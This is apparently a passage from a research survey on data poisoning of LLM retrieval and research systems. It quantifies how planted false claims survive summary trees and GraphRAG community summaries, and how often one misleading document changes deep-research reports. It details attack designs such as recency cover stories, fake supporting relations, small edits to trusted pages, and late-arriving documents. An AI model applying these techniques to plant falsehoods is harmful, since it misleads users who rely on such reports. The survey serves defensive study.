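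If the claim survives the first merge with probability 0.8 and each of the remaining three with probability 0.5, it reaches the root's answer with probability 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.10. An uncontested claim that survives each of the four merges with probability 0.8 reaches the root's answer with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. A claim about a fabricated product like the Apollo-9 fitness tracker would be uncontested.

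A merge can also make a contested claim look uncontested. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example that compares sources about a drug recall. The company blamed an outside solvent supplier for an impurity, while investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced the contamination to the company's own plant. A model's one-pass summary gave only the supplier explanation, so a node above that summary would receive no sign of the disagreement. This single example doesn't show how often models resolve conflicts without reporting them.

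Labelled fields may help less here than elsewhere. In Kwon's experiment, three of the six claims on which the labelled format performed worst had sources that disagreed. The format had one field for the source and one for certainty, so two conflicting attributions had to fit in fields meant for one.

### Why merges are not independent

The survival model multiplies probabilities as if the merges were independent. In practice they are not, partly because the same model often performs them all. Once a claim has passed through one summary, it is already in wording that the model tends to produce, so the next call is less likely to change it.

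*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Cao and Dou took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and passed each one through five successive summaries, giving each call only the text from the previous call. They used five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, first with one model writing all five summaries and then with a different model at each stage.

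When the same model wrote every summary, most of the change to the claims happened in the first one. 74.7% of claims were still equivalent to the original after the first summary and 62.7% after the fifth. If each summary had independently preserved 74.7% of the claims it received, only 23% would have remained equivalent after the fifth.

With different models, the share fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. The sharpest drop, from 79% to 42%, came at the fourth stage, with the switch to Mistral 7B. Cao and Dou always used the models in the same order, so they could not separate a model's effect from that of its position. Mixing models did little to correct the claims. By the end, 29% of outputs had added new information to the original claim, 21% contradicted it, and 12% had drifted away from it or lost it.

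If expanded versions, which still contain the original claim, are counted along with equivalent ones, 77% of claims survived five stages with one model and 60% with mixed models. The average survival rates per stage were about 95% and 90%. Each input contained only one claim, so the same models would probably keep a smaller share when merging ten documents, where claims compete for space.

Differences between claims create another kind of dependence. If half of all claims have s = 0.95 and the other half have s = 0.05, the average of 0.5 would suggest that about 6% of claims survive four merges. About 41% would actually survive, nearly all from the first half. An attacker can choose a claim from that half, perhaps after trying several versions on a similar model, so an average survival rate for ordinary claims may greatly understate the rate for a carefully written one. Several copies of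 the same model also share tendencies, which would weaken a vote among them at one node.

### How hedges and attributions disappear

A claim can survive all four merges and still become broader than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. They looked for broadened conclusions, such as a past-tense result about trial participants that became a present-tense statement about patients in general. One trial had found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option.

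Across different prompts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. In summaries of full medical articles, the models' odds of giving a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those of human experts. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised. All of these models are now old, and the source texts were genuine research.

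Newer models similarly tend to increase the certainty of claims. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a radiology report mentioned lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a model's paraphrase named it as the cause. On single sentences, most of the five models tested raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In tasks on whole academic abstracts, including summarising, certainty changed in 15–25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers regard the whole-document results as preliminary because they had validated their measure against human judgments only for sentences.

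The effect of repeated rewriting varied by field. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of making a sentence more certain, the figure after five would have been 67%, so here too the later steps added less than the first. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. A deeper tree may therefore affect the wording of some claims considerably more than others.

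Once a summary omits a hedge, later nodes have little chance of restoring it. *MaxIM* (2026), which studies summaries that a model updates step by step, notes that a relevant detail left out of one summary is lost unless the model encounters it again. In a tree, the model could encounter it again only if another branch contains the same information.

Claims from informal sources may be especially likely to lose their hedges. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), an earlier study of text that AI systems save to memory, found this kind of loss far more often in conversational hearsay (55%) than in business email (7%). If the same holds for summaries, a claim planted in a forum comment would tend to lose the attribution that should make a reader doubt it. An attacker could also plant a cautious claim, which is harder to refute, and rely on successive merges to strengthen it. None of these studies tested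 that strategy.

Simple instructions don't reliably fix the problem. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion. Belem and colleagues had more success with a set of instructions that included one to preserve certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty became roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still shifted in one direction or the other. Removing randomness from the models' output cut the odds of overgeneralising by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common. The two studies measured different things in different models, so a system's designer would have to test both remedies on the model in use.

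Attaching a record to each claim seems to work better. When Cao and Dou attached each claim's source, evidence and support status and used the same model throughout, more than 96% of claims remained equivalent at every stage. This method preserves false claims just as well as true ones, but the label "unsupported" usually stays attached. At each stage, 84–94% of the outputs kept the complete record.

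### When generated articles become sources

The summarising and rewriting experiments so far in this section used ordinary or unsupported claims. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, deliberately created a false version of each of 12 facts, such as the location of a NASA briefing about Mars. Four models then wrote short articles over five rounds from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate accounts.

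Each writer received twelve items, six with the false version and two with the correct one. From the third round on, Liu varied two of the remaining items. In one condition they were articles the models had generated in the previous round, and in the other they were outside accounts, three-quarters of them false. By the fifth round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when generated articles were reused as sources and in 85 of 96 when they were not, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.5).

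Endorsement moved the other way, with 14 of the 96 articles endorsing the false claim when generated articles returned, compared with 22 in the other condition. The interval for this difference includes zero, so it may be due to chance. In both conditions, models repeated the false claim far more often than they endorsed it, usually by attributing it to someone or presenting an unresolved dispute.

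This looks like the opposite of the increase in certainty that Belem and colleagues found, but their models rewrote a single text with nothing to contradict it, while Liu's writers received conflicting accounts in every round. Uncontested claims may therefore tend to end up presented as facts, while contested ones remain attributed to a source.

Liu also tested whether removing the false detail would stop it from spreading, by replacing it with a generic reference in articles that mentioned the false claim without endorsing or rejecting it. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Across the 12 facts, this made almost no difference. In the first of two samples, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the earlier articles were intact, and 36 did after the edits. In the second sample, 36 of 48 did both with and without the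 edits.

This is probably because the writers could still find Houston in their other sources. The result is therefore hard to apply to a tree, where a higher node receives no fresh copies of the planted document. Removing a detail from the only summary that contains it might work much better there. The result for a misreported quotation, one of three additional facts, weakly supports this. After the edit, one model stopped repeating the false version in both samples, although another stopped in only one. Because false accounts outnumbered correct ones three to one, the experiment also can't show what a single planted document would do.

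Checking intermediate summaries only for endorsement of the false claim is a poor safeguard. In the condition where generated articles returned, this check would have passed 82 of the 96 articles, and most of those still contained the complete false claim for the next writer to use.

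## Poisoning graph indexes and their community summaries

If a tree assigns documents to nodes at random, a false claim may pass through several merges before it is merged with any contradicting evidence. Microsoft's GraphRAG groups material by subject, so a false statement about a drug should end up beside true statements about it. This weakens simple attacks, but an attacker who understands the grouping can use it to make one false statement affect many answers.

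### What happens to a planted sentence

GraphRAG's model writes short descriptions of the entities and relations it finds in each chunk of text, so a planted sentence enters the graph only if the model extracts something from it. A sentence that merely repeats a likely question would help a passage rank highly in ordinary RAG, but it adds no relation to the graph. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that commands addressed to the AI fail for the same reason. But the original chunk also stays in the index, so a sentence the model skips can still affect an answer.

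The system then joins the extracted pieces into one graph and combines the descriptions that different chunks give of the same entity or relation. True descriptions may outweigh a false one at this point, but if the false one survives, it loses its connection to its source. He (2026) found in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* that the combined descriptions in LightRAG, a lighter system of the same type, include no record of the documents they came from.

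The system next divides the graph into communities and summarises each one. According to Chen and colleagues, a claim with few links to the rest of the graph tends to end up in a small, isolated community, which the system ranks low when answering questions. A claim attached to a prominent entity joins a larger community and may enter a summary that the system uses for many questions.

*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) describes the two ways GraphRAG answers questions. Local search finds the entities most similar to the question and gathers their relations, the chunks that mention them and the summaries of their communities. Global search merges partial answers from batches of community summaries and ignores individual entities. A planted sentence can therefore reach a global answer only through a community summary, but can also reach a local answer through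 relations or chunks.

### Why simple poisoning works less well

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PoisonedRAG, which plants texts written for one particular question, on both ordinary RAG and graph indexes. They used four sets of about 300 questions that each required linking several facts. For every question, they planted five texts of up to 30 tokens. The table also includes GRAGPoison, their own attack designed for graph indexes.

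| Question set | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by 11 to 31 percentage points on GraphRAG, and results on LightRAG were similar. Liang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the model filters text during extraction. It may leave out the important part of a planted text, and when it reads true and false statements in the same context, it tends to describe the facts accurately.

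The second is that local search favors well-connected entities. It ranks relations between two already selected entities above relations that include only one. Within each group, it puts relations between entities with many links first. An entity that appears only in a planted text has fewer links than an established one, so the false relation often fails to reach the model that writes the answer.

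These rates count any wrong answer as a success, so they may include mistakes that GraphRAG would have made without an attack. This is less of a concern for GRAGPoison, because an adapted version still succeeded 74–95% of the time when only answers the attacker had chosen in advance counted as successes.

### One false relation, many questions

GRAGPoison exploits the fact that different questions often depend on the same relation. For example, questions about how to detect and how to stop the Stuxnet malware both depend on which technique it uses, so one false statement about the technique can spoil both answers. The attacker doesn't need to see the graph, and instead uses a model to infer the relations behind the target questions and repeatedly pick the relation shared by the most questions not yet covered.

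For each chosen relation, the attacker plants a false alternative and several supporting relations that make it look well connected. The default attack used three versions of the false relation and five supporting entities. Raising the number of supporting relations from zero to three increased success by 40 to 60 points, which fits the explanation that GraphRAG normally ignores poorly connected claims. Going from five to ten added only about one point.

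The planted text also explains away the true relation, much as CorruptRAG dismisses a correct answer as outdated. Leaving out the claim that the false relation was more recent lowered the attack's success by 18.3 points on average. Success fell by 11.6 points without the reason for the supposed change, and by 7.0 without the explicit denial of the true relation. So even when the index brings the true and false statements together, the model may choose the false one.

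The paper's headline success rate of up to 98% comes from tests in which the attacker knew the graph. When the attacker did not know the graph, the best success rate against GraphRAG using text written by GPT-4o was 96.4%. The paper's introduction says the attack needs 68% less text than PoisonedRAG, but its results show that it needed 68–84% as much: GRAGPoison used 105 to 133 tokens per question, compared with 138 to 165 for PoisonedRAG. An attacker who wanted particular wrong answers needed about as much text as PoisonedRAG used.

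Each false relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average. Multiplying this by the tokens per question gives roughly 270 to 430 tokens per relation, which would easily fit in one document. Liang and colleagues scattered the texts across different chunks to give the extracting model several chances to find them. Success fell by only about four points without scattering, so a single planted document might work nearly as well, although they did not test one.

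A larger collection offered little protection. The researchers rebuilt the MuSiQue index from a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the documents. The attack's success rate fell only from 92.5% with the smallest collection to 89.2% with the largest.

Most of the defences they tried did little:

- Rewording the question lowered success by at most 2.9 points, because the reworded question still led to the same entities.
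- Letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered success by 0.9 to 5.8 points.
- Comparing the reasoning in three answers to the same question stopped roughly 10% of successful attacks on geography and medicine, but it was ineffective on cyber-security.
- Perplexity filtering was no better than chance on text written by GPT-4o. With text written by the small Llama 3.1-8B, catching 80% of the planted texts meant flagging 60% of the clean ones.

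Labels were the exception. Rating suspect texts three out of five for trustworthiness and clean ones five out of five cut the attack success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. But the researchers already knew which texts to mark down, and a real system would have to work that out first.

### A weaker result, and a route around filtering

A thesis by He gives reason to doubt that attacks aimed at the graph are generally stronger than ordinary text poisoning. It compares two attacks on a LightRAG index of UK building regulations, with five planted passages for each of 150 questions. The attack modelled on GRAGPoison succeeded on 22 questions (15%), while ordinary text poisoning in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 (22%). Liang and colleagues had reported success rates of 77–95% for GRAGPoison on LightRAG.

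Two differences between the experiments could explain much of this gap. To keep the comparison with text poisoning clean, the thesis version claimed that a conflicting rule applied in a different situation, not that a newer rule had replaced the old one, so it lacked the part of the cover story that had mattered most in the earlier tests. The scoring was also stricter, because an answer counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's value and none of the correct ones. The correct value was missing from about half of the answers under the graph attack, so many answers were damaged without counting as successes.

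The thesis also reports that with a single planted passage, ordinary text poisoning succeeded in 16.0% of answers for one half of the questions and 10.7% for the other, although every answer cited the passage. With five passages, the rates rose to 21.8% and 26.7%. The single passage was already retrieved every time, so the extra passages must have worked by increasing the planted share of the evidence the model read.

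One defence in the thesis allowed only chunks from an approved list of documents into the model's context. It cut the graph attack's success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% without causing the system to refuse questions. When the attack still succeeded, the answer never cited a planted chunk. In two such cases from a repeat of the test, He captured the model's full input and found the false claim in the descriptions of entities and relations. The filter had removed the document's text, but a paraphrase of its claim was still in the graph.

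A genuine amendment to the regulations got past the filter in the same way. He wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly when the amendment was not in the index, 16 when it was in the index and on the approved list, and 17 when it was in the index but the filter withheld its chunks. Checking documents only when someone asks a question is therefore too late for this kind of index, and the check has to come before the model extracts anything from them.

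### Presenting a falsehood as the latest development

KEPo relies on recency even more than GRAGPoison does. The planted text starts with an invented background, gives the true answer, describes growing doubts about it, and ends by presenting the false answer as current knowledge. It attributes the change to a dated, authoritative source. Around 100 words is enough, as success rose little beyond that length.

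Chen and colleagues explain the design with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a new text Y is to a language model that has already read X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|).

Here p(Y | X) is the probability that the model assigns to Y given X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A story that leads gradually from known facts to a falsehood should be less surprising per token than a bare contradiction of those facts, and the researchers expect it to connect better with the rest of the graph. Their derivation assumes that the story is more predictable than the bare falsehood, and part of the reduction in surprise per token comes from averaging over a longer text. The experiments are better evidence. On questions about stories, removing both halves of the invented history lowered the attack's success rate on LightRAG from 50.7% to 29.3% in global search and from 63.3% to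 36.6% in local search.

The building-regulation tests included a similar attack, using three invented notices that claimed a 2026 amendment had changed a required measurement. Each notice was tested three times on each of two indexes. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said it had replaced the original, so a builder who followed them would have used the wrong measurement. The scoring program still marked many of the answers as correct because they also mentioned the old value. Three notices are a small sample, but the test used a 2026 DeepSeek model and official regulations.

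### Editing a few words of existing text

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, studied attackers who cannot add documents but can edit ones that the system already trusts, such as Wikipedia pages. Their first attack, TKPA, aims at particular questions. It starts by looking for a community in which a small edit would have a large effect, using the score

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L).

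D measures how many links the target entity has within the community, C measures how often the entity lies on the shortest paths between others, and L is the length of the community's summary. A central entity in a community with a short summary gets a high score. The attacker then ranks the chunks linked to that entity and its neighbours by their position in the graph, relevance to the question and emotional tone, and uses a model to rewrite the highest-ranked chunks.

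The attack produced the intended answer to 93.1% of target questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and 91.2% about Japan's asset price bubble. PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 69–72% on the same material. Rewriting one chunk gave a success rate of 55.8%, rewriting two gave 81.3% and rewriting three gave 91.2%. Further edits added little.

These edits were small but larger than the paper's introduction suggests. The 48 changed words it cites are the minimum for *The Little Prince*, where the average was 155. The averages for the other two texts were 325 and 334. The percentages are less reliable than the counts because the paper lists *The Little Prince* at 94,496 words, several times the book's length. The totals may be counts of characters. The attacker in the study is not supposed to see the graph, but computing the score requires the graph's links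 and communities. An attacker would probably have to build a substitute graph from the same public text and hope that it resembled the real one.

The second attack, UKPA, changes pronouns and other references instead of planting a claim. The system then no longer links passages about the same entity, and splits that entity into several, each with part of the evidence. Changing 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in a Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian war reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85% on both.

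Only 28% of the relations in the original GraphRAG graph of the war page remained after the edits. Some of that change may have had nothing to do with the attack, because model-based extraction varies from run to run and the researchers did not compare the result with a second graph built from unedited text. They also wrote only 20 to 30 questions per document. If the effect is real, it could help other attacks, because splitting an entity might separate a planted claim from the evidence against it, but nobody seems to have tried that combination.

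A perplexity filter detected almost none of the edits from either attack, and a model prompted with a few examples did little better. Wen and colleagues say GraphRAG draws its answers from community summaries, and they intend their edits to reach those summaries. But they measured final answers, not how often the summaries contained the false claims.

### What reaches a global answer

*GraphRAG under Fire* mainly tests local search, which is less relevant than global search to a report on a whole collection. KEPo's experiments cover both. The table averages results over questions about stories, questions about medical guidelines, and questions from the MuSiQue dataset. PoisonedRAG used five planted texts per question, while the other attacks used one. This probably put GRAGPoison at a disadvantage, since it normally spreads its supporting relations over several texts.

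| Attack | Ordinary RAG | Local search | Global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 54.1% | 18.7% |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 10.7% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 72.2% | 31.7% |

All four attacks worked equally well on ordinary RAG, so testing them only on a single retrieval step would not have shown how differently they perform on a graph. Global search resisted every attack much better than local search. Even so, one text of about 100 words changed nearly a third of global answers, and 27.1% of those that had been correct before the attack. Success also depended strongly on the material: it was above 40% on stories and medical guidelines but only 10.3% on MuSiQue.

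Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates to ranking, because global search compares the question with summaries of whole communities, which a short planted text can rarely dominate. Their figures for LightRAG suggest that ranking isn't the whole explanation, because global search retrieved the planted text more often than local search did, yet the attack succeeded less often. On the medical guidelines, the planted text was among the top ten results for 78.2% of questions in global search and 69.1% in local search, and the attack succeeded in 42.5% and 57.4% of cases respectively. If every success came from a question with the planted text in the top ten, the model adopted the claim in about 54% of exposed cases in global search and 83% in local search. This pattern may not carry over to community summaries, because He describes LightRAG's global mode as a search over relations and themes.

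The GraphRAG results in the experiment also came from a simplified program, nano-GraphRAG, which gives the model only the top-ranked communities. In Microsoft's version, the model reads all the summaries at the chosen level in batches, and the system scores the partial answers before merging them. A false claim in a summary would therefore be more likely to reach a model, but it could still be dropped during the scoring or another merge. It is unclear which effect would be larger. There appears to be no published test of planted documents against Microsoft's original form of global search.

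Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, tested the effect of false summaries by assuming an attacker who could directly edit a finished index. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, changing summaries turned 48.5% of previously correct answers to HotpotQA questions into wrong ones, compared with 91.7% for adding misleading links between entities. The paper gives the share of the index altered as 0.1% in one place and 4.74% in another, so the size of the attack is uncertain. The comparison still suggests that a false summary often does not determine the answer, at least for factual questions where the model has other material to draw on.

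There also appears to be no published test of planted documents in trees built from clusters. The best-known design, *RAPTOR* (2024), embeds chunks, clusters similar ones, summarises each cluster, and repeats the process on the summaries (*Evolve*, 2026). The average cluster contains about 6.7 items. If the clustering works well, a planted claim would first be summarised alongside five or six related pieces of text, so a contradiction would be more likely to appear while the model could still read the original wording.

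RAPTOR could undo some of that protection when it answers questions, because it searches every level of the tree. A claim that the first summary left out can still reach the answer from the original chunk. RAPTOR also builds its tree once and never updates it, so deleting a planted document later would leave its claim in every summary that included it.

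## How often one misleading document changes a research report

In experiments on search and research agents, planted sources have succeeded from under 5% to over 90% of the time. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, such as how the source reached the agent, when it arrived, and which model read it.

### A hundred tasks with a known false answer

The most direct measurement for full research reports is the 54.7% average adoption that Zhu and colleagues found with one misleading document. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research questions, and had a model invent one specific false conclusion for each. They then checked all 100 conclusions by hand to confirm that they were false. The same model wrote supporting documents in four styles, attributed to five institutions at each of three levels of authority:

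4 styles × 3 levels × 5 institutions × 100 tasks = 6,000 documents.

After filtering, 5,933 remained. In one task, the user asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted documents claim that a new version of a well-known chemistry program has a feature that solves the problem, and they cite an invented benchmark and an invented review as support. As with the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, probably nobody has published a denial.

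Zhu and colleagues ran the tasks on two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. They added the misleading documents to what the agents' searches could return, alongside genuine web results. A judge model counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned, quoted or refuted it. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

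Except when they varied the number of documents, the researchers allowed up to three per run, and by default these looked like papers from high-authority institutions. Under that condition, the results split into exposure and adoption given exposure as follows:

| Agent and model | Retrieved a misleading document | Adopted the conclusion, if retrieved | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
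| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to its report writer fairly directly, while WebThinker splits the task into narrower searches, compresses what it finds into notes, and drafts the report section by section. WebThinker had a lower adoption rate on average, 55% against DeerFlow's 67%, but this is weak evidence that repeated compression filters out false claims. The difference was statistically significant only with Intern-S1-Pro, where about 17 of the 21 points arose because WebThinker retrieved the misleading documents less often. With DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the strongest of the three models, the two agents were only five points apart. In the WebThinker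 runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, the agent recalled false evidence from early in its research and reused it when writing, so the extra layer of notes was not a reliable filter once the agent had read the document.

### Pages that agents keep finding

In five of those six combinations, the agent retrieved a misleading document in more than 90% of tasks. A real attacker can't count on that, because the document first has to appear in an ordinary web search. WARP, the attack in Zhang and colleagues' study of user-generated content, avoids this problem by using editable pages that agents already retrieve.

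Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three agents to measure how often such pages recurred. STORM retrieved 163 editable pages for at least two questions on the same topic, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. The overlap depended heavily on the topic. STORM had 48 recurring pages for questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements. The researchers chose topics on which people rely on advice from online communities, so overlap on other topics is probably lower.

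Recurrence measures whether the same page appears across different users' questions, not how many sub-questions within one run lead to it. The second measure would be closer to a document reaching several branches of a report. A page that keeps appearing however people phrase their question will probably also appear for several of the agent's own queries, but this is an inference.

For the main attack, the researchers added about 13 words naming an invented product, service or other entity to the editable page that each agent retrieved most often for each topic:

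| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the added text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned the name, if the agent received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The first three rows cover all runs, while the last covers only those in which the agent received the altered text. OmniThink probably did best because the chunks it selected as relevant did not always include that text.

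These 13 words had a better position than an ordinary forum comment would, because the software added them to the search engine's snippet for the page. An attacker who posts a comment can't make the search engine quote it there. Snippets are typically about 25 words long, so the added words made up roughly a third of what the agent read from that page.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, altering three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of everything the agents retrieved. When an agent received it, the report mentioned the invented name 53% of the time with Co-STORM, 41% with STORM and 30% with OmniThink. The corresponding rates for three altered snippets were 62%, 52% and 42%. Putting the text at the end of a long thread lowered the rate by only about 9 to 12 points, and the drop would perhaps be smaller for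 a comment near the top.

Agents also mentioned the planted claim more often when it suited the topic. Among runs that received the altered snippet, 45–100% mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent, but only 0–30% mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Each topic had few runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. The models may simply be more likely to discount unknown cryptocurrencies, which would be reasonable.

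After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed their moderation practices. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from posts about supplements with little evidence behind them, and tested whether Co-STORM would recommend a compound that does not exist. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports named the compound, which is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those for which the agent received the text. The 46.5% rate is close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, so the attack succeeded less often overall mainly because the agent found the altered pages less often with these more varied questions.

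Some commercial agents may be much more exposed than others. On the original 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling an internet subscription in 19 reports. The researchers did not attack either product, because that would have required publishing false content on the live web.

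### Whether more documents add influence

In the open-source agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, the first misleading document did nearly all the damage:

| Misleading documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adoption | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

This is quite unlike the PoisonedRAG results, where adding planted texts steadily raised the attack's success rate until all five retrieved texts were planted. A research agent reads many other pages, so a few more planted ones don't crowd out the genuine evidence as they did in PoisonedRAG. The planted documents for each task also made the same claim with the same invented figures, so a second one gave the agent little new reason to believe the claim.

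The effect of adding documents probably also depends on how often agents find the first one. If they almost always find it, adding more can't increase exposure much. In the WARP attack, exposure had more room to increase. When Zhang and colleagues altered three pages instead of one, the share of reports mentioning the invented name rose from 31% to 41% with Co-STORM, from 37% to 46% with STORM and from 22% to 33% with OmniThink. For STORM and OmniThink, most of the increase came from agents receiving the altered text more often. For Co-STORM, more of the increase came from reports mentioning the name more often once the agent had received the text, perhaps because it saw the name on several pages.

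Altering more pages did not always put the invented name into more reports. Altering every page that an agent retrieved from one subreddit or similar section of a site raised OmniThink's exposure to 86%, but its reports mentioned the name in only 20% of runs, slightly less than with one altered page.

Unlike the open-source agents, Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one misleading document, 54% with three and 50–56% with four or five. Zhu and colleagues could not alter its web searches, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left online search switched on. If Gemini read the supplied material every time, the extra documents must have made the claim more convincing, not easier to find. Agreement between sources would then help an attacker against at least one commercial system. But supplying the documents directly might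 have led Gemini to give them more weight than ordinary search results, and the experiment can't separate that effect from how Gemini normally weighs sources.

### Early and late arrivals

Zhu and colleagues found that changing when the open-source agents encountered the documents had a much larger effect than adding more documents. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first set of search results, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when the researchers added them to the last set of results before the agent wrote its report. In that last condition, adoption was at least 77% for every combination of agent and model.

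Part of the jump between the middle and the end may have occurred because documents in the middle condition had to be relevant to one of the agent's searches, while the late ones went into the final results regardless. Comparing the first and last searches is fairer because the researchers put the documents straight into the results in both cases. The 45-point gap between them suggests that later research often displaces or contradicts something the agent read early. This pattern was clearest in WebThinker, which adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports when the documents came first and 87.7% when they came last. Its apparent resistance to early documents therefore depended on having time to find other evidence.

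The documents' position within a single list of search results hardly affected adoption, which was 66.2% when they were at the top, 65.5% when they were spread through the list and 64.5% when they were at the bottom.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *SafeSearch* that later searches help. They added one unreliable website after the five genuine results of an agent's first search and left any later searches unchanged. Their tests covered 300 cases in five categories, including misinformation, hidden advertising and prompt injection. Luo and colleagues classify this way of adding a website, along with an attack called Breadcrumbing, as control over search results.

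With GPT-4.1-mini, the planted site succeeded in 90.5% of tests when the agent ran one search and answered, 77.8% when it could choose to run up to three, and 57.4% in a deep research design that broke the question into parts. Dong and colleagues found that the number of searches explained much of the difference. When they raised the second design's limit from three searches to nine, its failure rate stayed at about 74%, because it usually stopped early. When they forced it to use every search, the rate fell to 50% with three searches, 44% with six and 37% with nine. The deep research design failed more often with nine forced searches, at 46%.

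This test favours continued searching, because every search after the first returned only genuine results. Extra searches might do less to dilute an editable page that keeps appearing in the results. An early document can also change what the agent looks for next, which *FORGE* (Pan, 2026) and Luo and colleagues' work on agenda seeding have examined. When a misleading document enters at the bottom of a tree of summaries, no node looks for new evidence, so the tree lacks the later research that protected WebThinker.

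### Authority, format and apparent support

To test the effect of authority, Zhu and colleagues changed a document's apparent publisher and told the generating model to keep the writing quality the same. Average adoption in the open-source agents fell only from 61.0% for high-authority institutions to 57.7% for medium ones and 46.2% for low ones, which included hobbyist forums. Gemini's adoption rate fell more sharply, from 54% to 46% and 8%.

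Format had a somewhat larger effect in the open-source agents. They adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document looked like a research paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. Gemini's rates followed the same order, from 54% down to 28%. The styles also differed in length and detail, although Zhu and colleagues treat this as an effect of presentation. Social media posts had less room for the invented benchmarks and surveys, so they may have been less persuasive partly because they appeared to offer less evidence.

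Bi and colleagues tested the effect of apparent evidence more directly with HAE-GEO, their benchmark of invented brands. Each of the benchmark's three levels of apparent support had 770 planted pages for 154 brands, an average of five per brand, so the comparison measures persuasiveness rather than quantity. The agents could also search 72,039 genuine pages. The researchers asked ten models 120 shopping questions and counted how often the answer favoured a fake brand after the agent had encountered it.

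One misleading document changed the final recommendation in an average of 43% of cases across the ten models with bare assertions, 48% with natural-looking pages and 51% with apparent corroboration. This modest average increase was not consistent across models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose much more, from 30% to 52%, while Kimi-K3's was slightly lower with apparent corroboration than with bare assertions.

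The effect on the agents' ability to recognise bad evidence was clearer. A judge model scored this ability from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 1.02 with bare assertions to 0.33 with corroborated pages. An agent can avoid recommending a fake brand without noticing that its reviews are fake, perhaps because a genuine product suits the user better. In a layered system, a later node may still recommend the fake brand, because a summary that repeats fake certificates without comment makes the case for it look stronger than it did to the first node.

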